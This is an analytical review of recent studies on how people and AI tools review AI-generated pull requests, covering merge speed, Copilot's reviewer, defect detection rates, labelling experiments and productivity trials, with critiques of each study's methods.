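Some agent pull requests merge in minutes and others lead to long discussions, so maintainers would benefit from knowing in advance which to expect. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on AIDev to predict which pull requests would require high review effort, defined as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. The model uses information available when a pull request opens, such as the number of changed lines, file types and description length.

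On pull requests from a later period, the model had an AUC of 0.96, which means that if it were given one random pull request that took a lot of effort to review and one that took little, it would rank the first higher 96% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Maintainers who flagged the fifth of pull requests with the highest scores would have caught 69% of those that took a lot of effort.

Size alone scored 0.93 in that test, so the other information added little. In repositories the model had not seen during training, however, its score fell to 0.83 and the score for size alone fell to 0.65. The drop suggests that much of the accuracy came from learning the habits of particular projects, such as how much discussion a 300-line change usually gets. This fits Russo's results, but Dao and colleagues still consider the pattern universal.

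More seriously, the number of comments measures how much attention reviewers gave a change, which may differ from how much it needed. A dangerous change that nobody examined counts as needing little review effort, and a model trained on such cases would assign the next one to the fast track. The predictions could help a project plan its reviewers' time, but they are a poor basis for deciding which changes can safely skip review.

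By Dao and colleagues' definition, agents abandoned only 3.8% of the 2,364 pull requests that received human feedback. The definition covers rejected pull requests with no new commit for more than 14 days after the feedback. Dao and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents often abandon a pull request once a person asks for changes, and that this wastes the reviewer's effort.

### Experienced maintainers after Copilot's launch

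Review work in public projects falls mostly on a small group of experienced contributors. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied how GitHub's release of a Copilot preview in June 2021 affected them. At the time, Copilot suggested code as developers typed but could not open pull requests.

The Copilot preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. Xu and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare projects and contributors in supported and unsupported languages from July 2020 to July 2022. They chose projects owned by Microsoft because its employees were likely to have early access. They could not see who used Copilot, so they estimated the effect of working in a supported language.

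The researchers called the quarter of contributors with the most commits before the preview "core" and the rest "peripheral". After the preview, core contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits, while peripheral contributors made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more commits after submission, which they interpret as a sign of lower initial quality.

The changes in commits may be partly a statistical artefact. Some people are in the top quarter only because they had an unusually busy year, and they would probably have made fewer commits the next year anyway. Similarly, some of the least active had an unusually quiet year and would probably have made more. A comparison with core contributors in the unsupported languages would remove this effect, but the researchers' equation uses the same monthly terms for core and peripheral contributors, so it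 doesn't fully remove it.

The increase in reviewing is harder to explain this way, because people whose activity is returning to normal would usually review less too. However, experienced contributors may move from writing code to reviewing it as a project grows, with or without Copilot. The study is therefore moderate evidence that easier code writing shifts work onto reviewers, but the 6.5% figure is of little use for estimating the effect of agents that open thousands of pull requests a day.

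### Why a merge might be fast

The speed at which agents' pull requests merge has at least three possible explanations, and there is some evidence for each.

Some agent pull requests may merge quickly because their changes are easy. Dao and colleagues found that agent pull requests merged within a minute had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the others, and that 7% touched critical configuration files, compared with 18% of the others. These differences fit that explanation, but they seem too small to explain a gap between minutes and hours.

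Agent pull requests may come from people the project already trusts. Russo found that project owners or members started at least 44% of agent pull requests, whereas they wrote 28% of the human ones. Developers may also have checked the code before opening the pull request. Codex works through the developer's own account, and 43% of its pull requests merged within a minute, compared with 0.1% of those that Copilot opened from its own account. If developers did read Codex's code first, the time to merge doesn't include that review. However, Claude Code also uses the developer's account, and only 3% of its pull requests merged that quickly, so this can't be the whole explanation.

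Finally, agent pull requests may get only light review. Russo found that 9.6% of them merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. The comments people write on agent pull requests are not obviously shallower. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers' comments on specific lines mention existing code outside the change, which requires some knowledge of the project. On agent pull requests, 6.5% of these comments did, with no robust difference from human pull requests in the same repositories. But this comparison excludes pull requests that nobody commented on, which are the main concern.

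The explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test with better data.

| If the main reason is | The gap in merge time should | Fast merges should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy changes | Disappear among changes of the same size, type and risk | Few faults |
| Trusted authors | Disappear when comparing a developer's agent-written changes with their own | No more faults than that developer's other work |
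| Light review | Remain in both comparisons | More faults than similar changes that people examined closely |

He et al. made a similar comparison to the second one at a company and found that AI-labelled pull requests took longer to merge than the same author's other pull requests. If the same were true in public projects, the fast merges there would have more to do with who uses agents and for what than with a general tendency to approve agents' code with little scrutiny, but public projects differ too much from that company to assume this.

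A fast merge doesn't necessarily mean a light review, since a developer may have spent an hour reading the code before the pull request was opened. To check, a project could give experienced reviewers a random sample of its fast merges, mixed with slower merges of similar size and type, without saying who or what wrote the code. If the reviewers found more faults in the fast ones, the original checks were probably too light. The project could go further and require a second reviewer for a random half of its routine agent pull requests before merging. The faults those reviewers caught would show what the project misses without them.

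## GitHub's automated reviewer as a natural experiment

If AI tools write more code than people can review, one remedy is to have AI review it too. GitHub released an AI reviewer for pull requests, Copilot Reviewer, as a public preview on 26 February 2025. It comments on possible bugs, security problems and breaches of coding standards, but a person still decides whether to merge. Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, announced that spring that the tool had reviewed more than 8 million pull requests, according to Entrepreneur India's *GitHub Surpasses Over 15 Million Users* (2025). By March 2026 it had completed 60 million reviews and accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. More than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request.

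*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines how Copilot's reviewer affected the workload of maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what enters it. All three researchers also worked on the study of Copilot's 2021 preview. They collected monthly records from March 2024 to February 2026 for 3,937 active repositories, mostly written in Python and with at least 100 stars. Maintainers counted as adopters once Copilot had reviewed a pull request they handled; 689 adopted the tool and 1,902 did not. The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences, comparing adopters with maintainers who had not yet adopted.

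### More pull requests after adoption

| Monthly outcome per maintainer | Estimated change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Pull requests from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |
| Lines added per bot pull request | +4% |

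The 8% average for human accounts combines an early rise with a later decline. Human submissions jumped in the first month after adoption, soon returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below those of the control group. Bot submissions rose throughout. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors at first welcomed the quick feedback and later lost interest or handed more of their work to bots. The evidence for the later decline comes from a small part of the sample, because only people who adopted in early 2025 had at least ten months of data afterwards.

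The percentages are approximate. To include months with no pull requests, the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, so the 10% increase applies to the count plus one. A maintainer who reviewed one pull request a month would then review about 1.2, a rise of about 21%, while one who reviewed 50 would review about 55, a rise of 11%.

Maintainers also may not have had more code to check. If human pull requests became 8% more numerous and 14% smaller, the total number of lines that people submitted fell by about 7% (1.08 × 0.86 = 0.93). Many small pull requests can still be more tiring than a few large ones, because each one interrupts someone, but the case for a heavier burden depends on counting pull requests rather than lines. Part of the 14% rise in comments may be Copilot's own output, because the measure covers all review comments on a pull request and doesn't separate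 those by people from Copilot's, which GitHub puts at about 5.1 per review.

### Maintainers adopted when they were busy

In a natural experiment, an outside event divides people into groups much as a lottery would. GitHub's release of Copilot Reviewer was an outside event, but projects chose whether and when to use the tool, which requires a subscription and some configuration. A project with a growing number of pull requests has more reason to use it, and would probably have received more pull requests afterwards even without it.

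The definition of adoption creates a second problem. If Copilot reviewed a random 5% of a project's pull requests and had no effect on anybody, a maintainer who handled two pull requests in a month would have a 10% chance of encountering a Copilot review that month (1 − 0.95²), while one who handled twenty would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). The recorded adoption date will therefore tend to fall in a busy month, and a quieter period will tend to follow. That alone could produce a first-month jump and a return to normal, though it would not explain why human submissions later fell below the control group's. Xu and colleagues excluded each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request, but that removes only one pull request from the busy month.

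They also repeated the analysis without repository owners' work on their own projects, since owners often decide on the tool themselves, and the results were similar. Another check measured how much each maintainer used Copilot instead of whether they had ever used it. The researchers report the same pattern, but the human estimate in that table is 0.216 with a standard error of 0.234, which is compatible with no effect. The table marks the estimate as highly significant, so either the numbers or the significance marking must be a misprint.

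### What the hazard ratios mean

To study speed, Xu and colleagues used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here the "event" is a merge. The hazard is the rate at which pull requests that are still open get merged at a given moment, and a hazard ratio divides one group's rate by another's. In the model they used,

hazard = the repository's own baseline hazard × e^β,

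so e^β is the hazard ratio. Because each repository has its own baseline, slow projects are compared only with themselves. The method can also use pull requests that never merged, which an average of merge times would have to leave out. Of the 643,272 pull requests in this analysis, 500,419 merged.

Compared with pull requests without a Copilot review, the ratio was 1.042 for Copilot-reviewed pull requests from humans and 0.785 for those from bots. The table shows what these ratios would mean if the comparison group merged at a constant rate of 0.1 per day, a value chosen only for illustration. Each group's median wait is 0.693 divided by that group's rate.

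| Pull requests | Hazard ratio | Merge rate per day | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Copilot review | 1 | 0.100 | 6.9 days |
| Human, with Copilot review | 1.042 | 0.104 | 6.7 days |
| Bot, with Copilot review | 0.785 | 0.079 | 8.8 days |

The gain for human pull requests is small, about seven hours in a wait of a week. The bot figure, 0.785, looks more serious, and Xu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that bots' contributions take longer to evaluate and match projects' needs less well. However, it mixes the effect of Copilot with any difference between bots and people, because the comparison group contains every pull request that Copilot did not review, and people opened most of those. If bots' pull requests merge at 0.75 times the comparison group's rate without Copilot, then Copilot sped them up by about 5%. If their usual rate is 0.90, Copilot slowed them down by 13%. The paper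 does not give the comparison that would settle this, between bot pull requests with and without Copilot review.

A low ratio can also mean that merges take longer or that reviewers reject more pull requests, because the model treats a rejected pull request as one whose merge nobody observed.

In a second model the researchers took account of size, measured by the number of added lines. At average size, a pull request with a Copilot review had a hazard ratio of 1.157 relative to one without. Each doubling of the added lines reduced that ratio by about 2%. Extending their estimates to much larger changes gives:

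| Size | Hazard ratio for Copilot review |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.16 |
| Ten times the average | 1.08 |
| A hundred times the average | 1.01 |

So the speed advantage shrinks slowly as pull requests grow and almost vanishes for very large ones. Size matters more than Copilot does. Without Copilot review, a pull request ten times the average size merges at a rate about 21% lower. People still chose which pull requests to send to Copilot, and a team may well ask for an AI review when it wants to merge soon.

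### The bots are mostly not AI agents

The bot results are weak evidence about AI-written code, because only 13 of the 119 bot accounts in the data were AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of the pull requests. The other bots follow fixed rules, such as opening a pull request whenever an outside library has a new version, so an expectation of friendlier review doesn't explain why they submitted more. It is more likely that maintainers who set up an AI reviewer set up other automation at around the same time.

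Much of the AI-written code is in the human group instead. Agents such as Codex open pull requests through the developer's own account, and the researchers did not try to detect AI use behind human accounts. Their data also end just before agents' share of pull requests rose steeply. Agents started 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The study therefore can't show how AI review affects the handling of agents' code.

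### AI use and the difficulty of keeping up

Newman and colleagues measured survey respondents' contact with AI review in four ways: whether they had used AI to review, how often they did, whether they had seen AI-generated comments on pull requests they were reviewing, and how often they saw them. They tested each measure against how hard respondents found it to keep up with reviews and how that difficulty had changed since AI-assisted authoring began.

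None of the measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who hadn't (r = 0.16, p = 0.006). Yet 68% of respondents said AI made them faster at reviewing, and 11% said it made them slower.

Both results can be right if a heavy load leads people to use AI. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could otherwise fill eight hours a day. In a made-up example where AI saves every user a fifth of their review time but busy reviewers are twice as likely to use it, users' heavier workloads could hide the saving.

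| | Hours a week without AI | Hours a week with AI | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 busy reviewers | 10 | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 other reviewers | 5 | 4 | 40 | 60 |

The 120 users average 6.7 hours of review a week, and the 80 non-users average 6.3. Using AI seems to be associated with more time spent on review, although it saved time for every user.

AI review may also create work. In the survey, 53% said AI comments were too long or complex about half the time or more, and 28% said they were difficult or slow to verify that often. But busy people may also turn to AI more, and neither the survey nor the Copilot study can separate the two effects, so the agreement between their results is weaker support than it seems. A company could get a much better answer by turning on an AI reviewer in a random half of its repositories and measuring how long people spend reviewing in each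 half.

AI review can also reduce the load if people stop reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review partly replaced human review, and something similar may be happening in public projects. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examined 518,000 merged pull requests that AI tools had reviewed and found that in more than half, no person commented or changed the code after the AI review. A person may have approved some of these without commenting, which the measure doesn't count. Whether it is safe for people to stop reviewing depends on what the AI reviewers miss.

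### Whether the comments are worth reading

Experts who checked 150 AI review comments for Zhang and colleagues judged that 60.7% identified real issues. If that rate held for Copilot, a typical set of five comments would contain about three real issues and two false alarms, which someone would have to tell apart. The researchers' main measure is whether developers acted on a comment. In spring 2026, developers acted on 75.5% of suggestions from the most precise tool, counting only pull requests on which a person did something after the AI review. Copilot was the most common tool in the data but did not reach the top five on any of the five scores the researchers published. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools the benchmark ranks.

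*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with less encouraging results, links AI reviewers to abandoned work. It used the AIDev dataset of agents' pull requests and selected those with review comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Of the 281 pull requests where only AI tools had commented, 45.2% merged, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 where only people had commented. It also examined the 98 pull requests with only AI comments that were closed without merging. In 60.2% of them, fewer than about a third of the comments raised something important.

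The data don't support their conclusion that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. When a pull request has no human comments, it is often because nobody on the project cares about it, and it would probably fail whatever the AI tool wrote. The share still open was also twice as high in the AI-only group (19.9% against 10.0%), as one would expect from neglect. The researchers examined only the failures. To connect noise with abandonment, they would also have needed to measure noise in the 127 AI-only pull requests that merged.

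The measure of noise is also rough. A comment counted as important if it contained certain keywords, such as those for crashes or security problems, so a comment explaining that a function returns the wrong total could count as noise. For Copilot, the average share of important comments was 19.8%, but that average comes from 24 pull requests, none of which were merged.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

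A review tool can make useful comments and still miss important defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect into one of 11 Python projects. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful by the study's standard.

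These defects were harder to spot than most, because each had passed the project's checks and was found only later. An AI reviewer that catches a third of such defects is valuable alongside a careful human reviewer, but would be a poor substitute for one. The strongest model in the test was GPT-5.2, so newer reviewers may do better. Every pull request contained a defect, so the test doesn't measure how often the tools would wrongly flag sound code.

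In Zhang and colleagues' data, the tool with the widest coverage had raised about half of the issues that developers went on to fix. This figure is probably too high, because a tool's comments prompt some of the fixes it is credited with catching. The tools' combined score for precision and coverage was nearly 28 points lower on pull requests of 1,000 lines or more than on those of up to 50 lines, mostly because they missed more issues. That may be one reason why Copilot's speed advantage fades as pull requests grow, and it is a problem for anyone hoping that AI review will handle the larger pull requests that AI authoring produces.

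The most recent test, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), used three current models, all Claude 5.5, as gatekeepers for 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering, and could run its own tests.

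| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, and even the most expensive setting cost only about 12 cents per review. The practical value depends on how many incoming patches are wrong. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at high effort would reject 91 of the 167 wrong ones and accept the other 76. It would also reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%, but about one in eleven would still be wrong.

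These rates are imprecise because they are based on only 55 wrong patches, all from one project. For Opus at high effort, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong patches accepted runs from about 33% to 58%. A larger doubt is whether the patches were really wrong. Shen and colleagues had an AI model judge whether the original problem report required the behaviour that each patch failed to deliver. The model judged that the behaviour was not required for 32 of the 55 patches and was required for only 6, with most of the rest unclear. If the model was right, many of the supposed mistakes were reasonable decisions to accept patches that met the report's requirements. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically clear for any of the three models reviewing the patches. No person validated the AI model's judgments, so the true error rate could be well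 below the published one or close to it.

Opus had probably also seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in those fixes that did not appear in the reports. This familiarity did not obviously help. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that drew on memory of the official fix, compared with 46% in the others. Memory may have made Opus overconfident, or the best-known problems may have had the most convincing wrong patches. A test on a private codebase would remove this uncertainty and better match how most companies use AI reviewers.

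## Experiments on how people check AI-generated code

In an experiment, researchers can show identical code to different people and vary only what they say about its origin. Ordinary projects don't offer this comparison, because nobody reviews the same change once as a colleague's work and once as an AI tool's. Researchers can also plant faults and count how many the reviewers find. Two recent experiments on AI labels included planted faults, but neither reports how many the reviewers caught.

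### Reviewers looked longer at labelled code

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Participants had up to ten minutes for each file, which came as a pull request of about 77 lines. People had written all of the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate October 2021. The researchers added faults such as a wrong variable or function call. In two of the four files, a comment attributed one or two passages to "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool. The researchers rotated these labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

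The study measures attention by total fixation time and saccade length. A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and total fixation time measures how long someone looks at a passage. A saccade is the jump between two fixations. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

The label increased fixation time by about 39% in the model's main estimate (0.33 on a logarithmic scale), with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. The increase was negligible for very short passages. It was about 5 seconds for a six-line passage that took 15 seconds without the label, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. The label had no detectable effect on saccade length.

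Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. This may be too pessimistic, because saccade length is a narrow measure of thoroughness. Reading a passage line by line twice produces eye jumps of the same length as reading it once, but most people would count the second reading as extra scrutiny. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 eye-tracking study in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more faults. It is unknown whether the same was true in their experiment, because they told participants that they would not assess performance and did not score the planted faults.

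The extra time may not all come from distrust of AI, either. Labelled passages also had coloured highlighting and came with the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, some to understand the code and others to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. Unlabelled passages had no description. Testing a third version, with the same highlighting and a description by a human author, would show how much of the effect is due to the word "AI".

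In interviews, 20 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 described different criteria, depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. Those with more trust in AI looked mainly for poor style and inconsistency, and those with less trust looked for errors of logic. Participants' accounts did not always match the recordings. One test manager reported paying little attention to AI-labelled code unless there was time to spare, yet spent longer on the labelled passages. Such mismatches are a reason for caution about the surveys, which rely on reviewers' descriptions of their own habits.

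The eye-tracking result is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that reviews of AI-labelled pull requests took longer, but a few extra seconds of looking can't explain hours of elapsed time.

### Disclosed AI use and reviewers' judgements

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, tested whether labeling code as AI-assisted changes reviewers' conclusions. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four snippets, for a total of 1,788 reviews. One sentence in the message accompanying each snippet stated whether AI had assisted with the code. The researchers also varied the fictional author's rank, from the lowest engineering level to principal engineer, and assigned both the AI statement and the rank at random.

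Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, ratings of the author or the number of comments. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06). But reviewers rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations higher, and its author's competence 0.18 higher, when the author was a principal engineer.

Earlier studies had found a penalty for using AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. More than 1,000 engineers took part in the experiment, according to LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025).

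Familiarity with AI could explain the difference. Butler and colleagues give the Chinese study's effect as −0.31 standard deviations overall, −0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and −0.02 among those who had. Adopters made up 41% of that company's engineers, so the two groups together should produce roughly

0.41 × (−0.02) + 0.59 × (−0.46) = −0.28,

which is close to the overall figure. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. With the same effects for each group, the expected result there is

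0.978 × (−0.02) + 0.022 × (−0.46) = −0.03.

This matches Butler and colleagues' estimate, but the interval around that estimate is wide, so the closeness of the match is partly luck. The calculation also doesn't show that using AI removes the bias. Early adopters may have thought well of AI from the start, and sceptics whose employers require them to use it could remain sceptical.

A simpler explanation is that many participants overlooked the sentence about AI. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether people had noticed it, but 28 of 238 optional written responses about AI-labelled snippets mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the others, so at least some people had. The penalty from the earlier Chinese study would be about −0.28 on Butler and colleagues' competence scale. If only 46% of participants noticed the label, that penalty would shrink to −0.13, the edge of the interval they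 reported. Their study therefore rules out the earlier penalty only if about half of the participants or more read the sentence. The author's rank was easier to see because it appeared in a header with the name and photo.

Reviewers may also respond differently when the label describes AI as the author rather than a helper. Butler and colleagues always presented a human author as responsible for the code. In a 2020 brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues, reviewers rejected patches more often when the label attributed them to a machine working alone. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, also attributed whole patches to AI. They had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws, then told them that a person had written one fix and an AI model the other, although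 AI models had written both. When allowed to reconsider, participants showed some tendency to switch to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the stated authorship. This is weak evidence about working reviewers, because most participants were students and their choices had no consequences. Still, the absence of a penalty at Microsoft may not apply to pull requests that coding agents open themselves.

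Ratings also don't show how carefully reviewers checked the code, since a reviewer who thinks badly of an author can still miss every bug. The study's closest measure of checking is the number of comments, which showed no sign of the extra strictness towards AI-authored code that reviewers described in Rahman and colleagues' survey. But comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on snippets with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment per review, which hides any difference between people who would have written no comments and those who would have written one. Three of the four snippets contained between two and four bugs, so the researchers could have used the same design to count how many the reviewers found.

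### How much time authors spend checking

Developers often read AI-written code before opening a pull request, so reviewers are usually the second people to see it. The best measurement of that earlier check comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in large, familiar open-source projects. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, although the developers had expected to save 24% of their time and believed afterwards that they had saved 20%.

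The researchers also labelled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. On 44 recorded tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. (Robbes and colleagues, in *Agentic Much?*, give the 9% as waiting time, apparently by mistake.) If a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up take about 11 of the 119 minutes, and waiting takes about 5. Developers also spent time writing prompts, but spent less time writing code and looking things up.

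The 9% is only a rough measure of checking. It includes repairs as well as reading, but leaves out checks that the researchers labelled as testing or debugging. It also reflects how often developers rejected the AI's suggestions, since they accepted fewer than 44% of them. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

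This care before submission may have spared reviewers extra work. Developers spent about as long on corrections after review with AI as without it, and Becker and colleagues judged the pull requests to be of similar quality, but they did not measure the reviewers' time. Developers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour they expected the task to take without it, so reviewers may have had more to read, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

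An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, which Robbes and colleagues summarise, found that programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions from GitHub Copilot and 14% writing new code. The earlier tool offered short completions while people typed, and the two studies divided up the working day differently, so the drop from 22% to 9% doesn't mean that checking became easier.

METR has since tried to update the trial with a follow-up in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, February 2026).

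| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers these later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Agents had also made time harder to record. If a developer spends an hour moving between three agents, each task could count as 60 minutes or 20, and the time spent checking each agent's output is just as hard to assign.

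METR's other work this year doesn't show how much time checking takes. From 5,305 records of seven employees' sessions with Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated that AI made tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, and treated this as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain. The estimate compares total time per task, so it doesn't separate out the time spent checking. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated a smaller gain in the value of the work, of 1.4 to 2 times. The survey also asked how people divide their working time and how they review AI's work, but METR has not analysed those answers.

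The 9% therefore describes tools from early 2025, which developers mostly used interactively inside an editor. For agents that work alone for hours, the share could be much higher even if nobody checks more carefully. Suppose a task takes 9 minutes of checking and 91 minutes of other work. If an agent cuts the other work to 21 minutes and the checking stays the same, checking rises from 9% of the time to 30%. Future studies should report minutes of checking per changed line as well as the share of time spent checking.

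### Reading speed and defects found

Many reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey reported more pressure to review faster, but the direct evidence on how rushing affects review comes from the formal inspections that preceded today's lighter reviews. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts the first evaluation of such inspections, which Fagan published in 1976. On one IBM system, inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8.

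Researchers could compare inspection speed with results because inspection teams recorded their hours and the lines they covered. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects figures from two such studies. The last column below is the reading speed multiplied by the share of lines in which inspectors found an error.

| Study | Lines read per hour | Lines with an error found | Such lines found per hour |
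|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

In Russell's figures, inspectors who went five times as fast found 78% fewer errors per line, but about the same number per hour. If speed caused the difference, shortening an inspection would reduce the errors found almost in proportion. For 1,500 lines of code, an inspection at 150 lines an hour would take 10 hours and find errors in about 56 lines, while one at 750 lines an hour would take 2 hours and find errors in 12. Russell's figures show only slight signs of the diminishing returns that Bartolucci and Vivo's model assumes.

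Causation could also run the other way, with errors slowing the inspection, because inspectors have to stop to record each error and may discuss it. If each one takes about nine minutes, six errors fill most of an hour, and the team covers few lines because the code is bad. Clean code would then go quickly and yield few errors, even with equally careful readers. That would also produce a nearly constant number of errors per hour. Nobody appears to have assigned the speeds in these studies at random, so the figures can't separate the two explanations. A third comparison in the same collection, by Ebenau and Strauss, has the same weakness. Inspectors found errors in 1.3% of lines in the inspections that Ebenau and Strauss classed as hasty, compared with 2.0% in the others.

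The share of existing errors each reader found would be a better measure, since it does not depend on how bad the code was. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) gives such shares for one organisation. Developers who reviewed their own code at more than 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. These figures do not isolate the effect of speed, because the faster readers were also checking their own code, and people easily overlook their own mistakes. Developers checking AI-written code did not write it themselves, so the 14% may not apply to them.

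The size of a change may matter as well as the speed of review. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* reports that Barnard and Price found inspectors caught 72% more errors when the pieces of code were smaller, though no experiment had varied size systematically at the time. If the effect is real, the growth in pull request size that Faros and DX measured would make defects harder to find, even for reviewers who keep to their usual pace.

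AI tools are adding to the workload of people who were probably already reading code faster than inspection research recommends. The usual recommendation was 100 to 200 lines an hour, but *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports speeds of 550 to 685 lines an hour and describes them as consistent with industry experience. That count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to particular parts of the code. Khojah and colleagues' participants had ten minutes for 77 lines, so anyone who finished a file covered at least 460 lines an hour. The old limits may be too strict for short, readable Python.

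### An experiment that would measure the cost of volume

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the number of defects people find in AI-written code changes as time runs short or volume rises. Iannone and colleagues gave every participant the same 75 minutes. Yabesi and colleagues studied urgency in a 2024 eye-tracking experiment, but with university students and without AI-written code. Recent studies of finding bugs in pull requests mostly test AI reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), for example, the first five findings from Claude Opus 5 included 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merge and 64.2% of those discovered afterwards.

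Bugs of that second kind would make good test material because they got past a real review. An experiment could randomly assign professional reviewers to check either 6 or 12 pull requests in two hours. Half of each group would receive AI-written changes, and the other half would receive human-written changes for similar tasks. Some changes should be sound, so that people who object to everything don't score well. Reviewers should be free to skim changes or approve them without opening them, as many teams do when they have a backlog. The main outcome would be the share of known defects that reviewers report, but the experiment would also record false alarms and reading time.

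The inspection figures suggest that reviewers will find a smaller share of defects as the number of pull requests grows. Suppose they find 60% of the defects in 6 pull requests. If they find a fixed number of defects per hour, they will find 30% in 12 pull requests in the same time. The share will fall less if they are good at spotting risky changes and concentrate on those.

To detect a drop half that large, from 60% to 45%, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

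(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² = 170

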